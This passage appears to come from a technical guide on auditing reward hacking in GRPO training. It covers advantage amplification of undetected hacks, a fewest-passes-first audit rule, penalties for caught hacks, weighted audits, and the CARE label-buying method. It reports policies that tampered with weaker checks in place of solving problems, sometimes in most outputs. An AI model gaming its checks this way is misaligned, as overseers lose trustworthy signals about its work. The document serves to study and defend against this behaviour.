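In the arithmetic experiments, the perfect checker scored every output in the training steps that used it. A team can also choose which outputs to audit within a step and spend a small budget on the audits that change the policy most. Two studies from 2026 show how to do this for a widely used training method. In both, the value of a check depends on the other outputs the policy generated for the same prompt.

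### How a reward becomes a comparison

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several outputs for each prompt and a checker gives each one a reward. Training then uses each output's advantage, which measures how it did relative to its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

*Follow the Winners* (2026) explains that training reinforces outputs that score above their group's average and suppresses those below it. If all the rewards in a group are equal, their standard deviation is zero and the advantages are set to zero, as in *Range-GRPO* (2026), so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

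The checker scores outputs one at a time, but the advantage compares their scores. Subtracting the group average from an output's reward gives the average difference between that reward and every reward in the group. Sixteen verdicts therefore imply 120 pairwise comparisons, and one wrong verdict affects 15 of them.

A hack here is an output that passes the cheap check without solving the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong outputs. How much it amplifies a hack depends on how many outputs pass. If k of 16 outputs pass and the rest get the same lower reward, then

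advantage of each pass = √[(15/16) × (16 − k)/k]

| Outputs that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.56 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 | −1.68 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

Training reinforces an undetected hack almost seven times as strongly when it is the only output that passes as when 12 outputs pass. It therefore reinforces hacks most strongly on prompts where honest attempts nearly always fail.

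Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 0, each pass then has an advantage of 1 minus the group's pass rate, as in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026). In a group of 16, the advantage is 0.94 for a lone pass and 0.25 for each of twelve passes. The lone pass still has the larger advantage, but the difference is smaller than it is with the division.

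### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, turn this into a rule for spending a limited number of audits at each training step:

1. Run the cheap check on every output and count the passes in each group.
2. Set the budget as a share of all the passes, such as a third.
3. Start with the group that has the fewest passes (but at least one), and audit every pass in it. Continue with the next group until one doesn't fit in the remaining budget.
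4. Audit that group with a probability that makes the expected number of audits equal to the budget.
5. Give each hack the audits catch a reward below that of an ordinary failure.

Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 passes, and the budget is nine audits, a third of the 27 passes. The team audits the groups with 1, 2 and 4 passes, which takes seven audits. Two remain, so it audits the group with 8 passes with probability 2/8. It doesn't audit the group with 12.

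The researchers prove that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks among rules that audit whole groups, choose groups only by their number of passes, and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that audits don't become more valuable as the number of passes rises. This assumption can fail if most hacks are in groups where many outputs pass.

The experiments tested the rule in two environments. In one, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs for LeetCode problems, with 16 outputs per prompt. In the other, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model combined given numbers to reach a target, with eight outputs per prompt. In both, the model could interfere with the weaker check instead of solving the problem, and a stronger check against the original problem exposed this. Each experiment ran for 40 steps, starting from a model that had already learned to hack on about a quarter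 of its outputs.

In the LeetCode environment, every audited run in this table had the same penalty and a budget of a third of the passes. Each range covers three runs, except that there was only one run without audits.

| What the researchers audited | Hacks in the last ten steps | Audits used |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 0 |
| Single passes, chosen at random | 46% to 56% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups, in random order | 36% to 52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
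| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |

Auditing in random order was hardly better than not auditing, but starting with the fewest passes removed hacking within about ten steps. It also took about half as many audits, because fewer outputs passed once the hacks were gone. Part of the benefit came from finding more hacks per audit. In the first five steps, when the policies were still similar, 55% to 63% of audits caught a hack when audits started with the fewest passes, compared with 44% to 46% in random order.

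Removing the hacks didn't produce a detectable increase in correct programs. After random-order audits, the policy tried to interfere with the check in 84% to 95% of its outputs, but the researchers counted about half of those outputs as correct because they also contained a correct program. On new problems, it interfered almost every time, whether the problems were easy or hard. It both interfered and failed the real tests in only 2% of outputs on the easiest third of problems, but in 32% on the hardest third. A team that audited only easy problems and recorded only whether each program worked would find little wrong with this policy, so an audit should also record how an output passed.

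Countdown-Code tested random order in only one run. At the end of that run, 50% of outputs contained hacks, compared with 0.1% under the fewest-passes rule, and the solve rate on new problems was 5.3 points lower.

### What a caught hack should score

The natural choice is to give a caught hack the reward of an ordinary failure, as the coding study that uses undivided advantages does. Li and colleagues found that this is often too lenient. They instead set the reward as far below a failure as a pass is above it:

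reward for a caught hack = 2 × (reward for a failure) − (reward for a pass)

In the LeetCode environment, a pass gets a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure gets 0.5, so a caught hack gets 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5.

In a group with four hacks and 12 failures, each hack has an advantage of 1.68 before the audit. If caught hacks score as failures, all 16 rewards are 0.5 and every advantage is zero, so the policy stops learning to hack from this prompt but doesn't learn to avoid hacking. If caught hacks instead receive a reward of −2.5, each hack's advantage becomes −1.68, and training discourages hacking as strongly as it would have encouraged it without the audit.

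This matters when the team can't audit every group, because suppressing hacks in the audited groups has to outweigh reinforcing the ones the team misses. The researchers compared the two rewards while auditing either eight or all 16 groups at each step.

| Groups audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps | Audits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at random | Same as a failure | 42% | 4,069 |
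| 8 with the fewest passes | Same as a failure | 46% | 3,348 |
| 8 with the fewest passes | Below a failure | 0.04% | 1,779 |
| All | Same as a failure | 3% | 5,161 |

These results come from single runs. In three later runs that audited everything, late hacking remained at 1% to 21% when hacks were scored as failures, while the lower reward eliminated it each time. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes didn't help when hacks only scored as failures, because hacking then spread to prompts where most outputs passed. The share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, so the eight groups with the fewest passes no longer held more hacks than random ones.

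An audit can't correct a mistake shared by every output in a group. If all 16 patches pass the cheap check and contain the same hidden bug, auditing them lowers all the rewards equally and every advantage stays at zero. The policy needs at least one output without the bug to learn from, so a team that finds a group like this would have to get a correct patch from another model or an expert.

### When the budget is too small

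With a budget of 20% of passes, the fewest-passes rule still removed hacking in the LeetCode environment. With a budget of 10%, late hacking remained at 40% and 45% in two runs. The smaller budget barely reduced the number of audits, because hacking kept the number of passes high. One of the 10% runs used 801 audits, while the 20% runs used roughly 800 to 870.

A much harsher penalty reduced hacking only temporarily. Li and colleagues lowered the reward for a caught hack from −2.5 to −11.5 while keeping the 10% budget. Hacking fell to 2% midway through the run, rose to 10% in the last five steps and reached 45% within ten steps when training continued. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a harsher penalty, since an extreme reward also increases the standard deviation. In a group of 16, no advantage can fall below −3.75. When all the passes are hacks, any reward below that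 of a failure produces essentially the same advantages.

Strengthening the correction after this division worked better. The researchers multiplied the change in each audited group's advantages by 3.1 to make up for the groups they hadn't audited. With a 10% budget, this reduced late hacking to 0.04% and used 456 audits. At an hour each, the audits for these 40 training steps would take more than four times the 100 hours in the worked case.

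A team can partly predict whether its budget will be enough to suppress hacking. Li and colleagues deeply checked the starting policy's outputs on about 1,000 prompts and added up the advantages that the hacks would have under each audit plan. If the total was negative, they predicted that training would suppress hacking. The predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they were recorded in advance. But one set of 1,000 groups in Countdown-Code took 5,250 deep checks, more than three times as many as the audits themselves. A team whose checks each take an hour could check only a much smaller sample.

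The size of the total was a poor guide. The researchers' rule for auditing parts of groups made the total more negative than the fewest-passes rule did, but in one test it ended with 48% late hacking, compared with 31% for the simpler rule. That test started 40 steps later in the unaudited run, with a 20% budget that had been enough from the earlier starting point. This suggests that audits should begin before hacking becomes common, though the evidence comes from only one run.

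### Bias and noise in audited training

The fewest-passes rule is biased, because it leaves hacks in the unaudited groups fully reinforced. Inverse-probability weighting can remove this bias, as it can when fitting a reward model. Li and colleagues describe a version of it from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman's blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, published in October 2026. Let A be an output's advantage under the cheap check, F its advantage if the team audited the whole group, and q the chance of auditing that group. The corrected advantage is

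A + (F − A)/q if the team audits the group

A if it does not

The average of these is F, so the expected update is the same as if the team had audited everything. The formula has the same form and the same drawback as the earlier correction for win rates. At a 28% audit rate, the change in an audited group is multiplied by 3.6, while the other groups get no correction at that step.

According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues analysed recorded attempts by coding agents without training a policy, and favoured auditing groups with *more* passes to reduce the variance of this estimate. Their aim explains why they gave the opposite advice. With weighting, the choice of groups to audit affects only the noise in the update, not its expected value. Without weighting, the choice changes the expected update because it determines which hacks remain reinforced.

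Reducing noise and suppressing errors can favour auditing different groups. Suppose each pass has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, caught errors score as failures, and the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of 16 with 12 passes, an audit may overturn several verdicts, and the expected squared change in the group's advantages is 1.04, compared with 0.09 for a group with one pass. At equal audit rates, the group with 12 passes adds 11 times as much noise, so reducing noise favours auditing that group. But each undetected error in it has an advantage of only 0.25, compared with 0.94 for an error that is the only pass in its group, so suppressing errors favours auditing the group with one pass.

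The conflict depends on how much effort each group takes to audit and on where the errors are. If every group takes the same effort, the square-root rule checks the group with 12 passes 3.3 times as often as the group with one. If the effort grows with the number of passes, it checks them at almost the same rate. In Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code data, the rates they chose to reduce the noise fell as the number of passes rose, so both aims favoured groups with few passes.

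Noise mattered in training. The table compares auditing methods in Countdown-Code, all with the lower reward for caught hacks. The last method had one run, and the others had three.

| Method | Late hacking | Accuracy on new problems, compared with fewest passes first | Audits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | below 1% | 0 | about 1,400 |
| Audit everything | below 2% | 2.2 points lower to 2.1 higher | about 5,000 |
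| Weighted audits of single outputs | below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | 1,225 to 1,355 |
| Weighted audits of groups, equal rates | 0.4% to 2.2% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | about 1,430 in one run |
| Weighted audits of groups, higher rates for few passes | 0.3% | 1.2 points lower | 1,498 |

Both weighted methods with equal audit rates suppressed hacking but lost accuracy. They are designed to produce the same expected update as auditing everything, which lost little or no accuracy, so the loss must come from noise or from how the audits were distributed. Auditing groups with few passes at higher rates recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the researchers used the 5,250 extra deep checks to set those rates. They didn't identify which part of the noise caused the loss.

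This is evidence for accepting some bias to reduce noise, but only in one environment. In the LeetCode environment, weighted audits of groups removed hacking in two runs and left 3.4% in the third, with no detectable difference in accuracy. Accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread, so the accuracy comparison is weak evidence.

Weighting single outputs can also fail if the trainer divides by the standard deviation afterwards. In Countdown-Code, the weighted reward for a caught hack is 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.9. If a group has four hacks and four failures, and the audits catch one hack, that hack gets an advantage of −2.42. The other three hacks get 0.59 each and the failures get 0.17 each, so training favors undetected hacks over honest failures. In a single run with this division, late hacking was 19%, compared with 0.8% without the division.

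The projected correction that Moya and colleagues tested on digit sequences did badly in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the policy in one step. An adapted version had a 65% hacking rate late in training, compared with 15% when the projection was removed. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to the method leaving the proxy reward unchanged, so every ordinary training step still reinforces the hacks. The adapted version also lacked the original's guarantees, and each version had only one run, so this is weak evidence against the method in general.

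Li and colleagues' results are also limited. The models were small, the runs lasted 40 steps and began after hacking had emerged, and nobody tested whether hacking returns later. The strong checks took few resources to run in both environments, and the researchers treated them as reliable. Test suites for real code are often unreliable. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited the tests in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks for coding agents. Agents trained on a cleaned set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than agents trained on an equally large, equally difficult set of the original tasks. If the strong check rejects a correct patch, the fewest-passes rule will suppress that patch as strongly as a hack, and most strongly when it is the only output that passed the weaker check.

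### Buying correct answers when a majority vote misleads

A team may have no checker, for example when its mathematics problems come without answers. Some developers then treat the policy's most common answer as correct and reward the outputs that agree with it. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which problems to get correct answers for in this kind of training. One correct answer lets the team score every output for that prompt, whereas each audit in the hacking experiments covered one output.

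Training on majority votes alone improved the policy at first, then quickly made it worse. Rewarding the most common answer makes it more common, so a wrong majority grows with every step. The votes became steadily less accurate before performance fell. When the researchers removed the prompts with wrong majorities, training remained stable, which suggests those errors were the main cause.

To measure how much a purchase would help, they define the corrective advantage gap. They calculate the group's advantages from the majority vote and again from the correct answer, then measure the distance between the two lists:

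gap = √[sum over outputs of (true advantage − advantage from the vote)²]

Plain uncertainty ranks the prompts differently. A common measure is the entropy of the answers. For eight outputs per prompt, some possible cases are:

| Split of answers | Correct answer | Entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agree | Given by none | 0 bits | 0 |
| 7 to 1 | The minority's | 0.54 bits | 5.66 |
| 5 to 3 | The majority's | 0.95 bits | 0 |
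| 5 to 3 | The minority's | 0.95 bits | 5.66 |
| 5, 1, 1 and 1 | One of the single answers | 1.55 bits | 4.88 |
| 5, 1, 1 and 1 | Given by none | 1.55 bits | 2.83 |

Entropy ranks the last two cases highest, but the 7-to-1 mistake does more harm because the vote reinforces the outputs that training should suppress. Entropy is also the same for the two 5-to-3 cases, even though obtaining the correct answer changes nothing when the majority is right. The gap is zero when all eight outputs agree on a wrong answer, for the same reason that an audit can't correct an error that all 16 patches share.

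The gap has a clear relation to training. For two nonzero lists of advantages, if the outputs affect the policy's parameters equally strongly and independently, the cosine of the angle between the update from the vote and the correct update is

1 − gap²/(2 × number of outputs)

With eight outputs, a gap of 5.66 gives −1, which means that the vote trains the policy in exactly the wrong direction.

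The team can calculate the gap only after buying the answer, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it in two stages:

1. A small neural network estimates the chance that each majority is right. It uses the policy's internal state, the split of answers and the lengths of the outputs. CARE keeps the majority label for the prompts with the highest estimates and reduces their weight according to the estimated chance of an error.
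2. For the remaining prompts, another small network assumes that the majority is wrong and estimates how many of the other outputs are right, which determines the gap. CARE buys answers for the prompts with the largest expected gap and drops the rest from that training step.

In a 5-to-3 split where the majority is wrong, the gap is 5.66 if the other three outputs are right and 2.83 if they are wrong too. If the network assigns these cases probabilities of 60% and 40%, the expected gap is 4.53. Each answer obtained from a check also becomes training data for both networks.

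The researchers tested CARE on about 17,000 mathematics problems with a budget of 20%. For the two larger models, it kept the majority label on 25% of prompts, obtained answers for 20% and dropped 55%. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Training labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
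| 20% bought at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% with the highest entropy, votes for the rest | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% with the largest true gap, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for every prompt | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE came within 1 point of full labelling for the smallest and largest Qwen models and within about 4 points for the middle one. It matched full labelling with Phi-4-mini, a model from another family. With a 40% budget, it matched full labelling for the smallest Qwen model.

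But the table overstates the value of choosing prompts by their gap. The other methods kept majority labels, many of them wrong, on every prompt they didn't buy an answer for, while CARE dropped most of its unreliable prompts. When Wang and colleagues trained the other methods only on bought answers, all of them improved, and CARE still beat most of them but by a smaller margin.

The table's fairest test of the criterion compares choosing which labels to buy by entropy with choosing them by the true gap, since both methods keep votes for the rest. The true gap did better by 3.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 2.6 for the 8-billion one and only 0.2 for the smallest. Even perfect knowledge of the gap barely helped the smallest model while wrong votes stayed in training. As with RLTHF, a team should also consider leaving out the cheap labels it doubts.

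Li and colleagues tried the same criterion against hacks in Countdown-Code, with access to all the strong checker's verdicts. Auditing by the true gap matched the fewest-passes rule on hacking and accuracy but used 648 audits instead of 1,403, mainly because it skipped groups in which an audit would change nothing. The number of passes is thus a useful but rough substitute for the gap, and a good predictor of the gap could at best roughly halve the number of audits in that environment. No one has yet tested CARE's predictions on hacks or code.

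CARE obtains answers only for prompts whose majority vote it rates as unreliable, and its networks train only on those answers. Like escalating only doubtful verdicts, this can miss errors in the votes rated as reliable. Obtaining answers for a few random prompts from that group would help here too.
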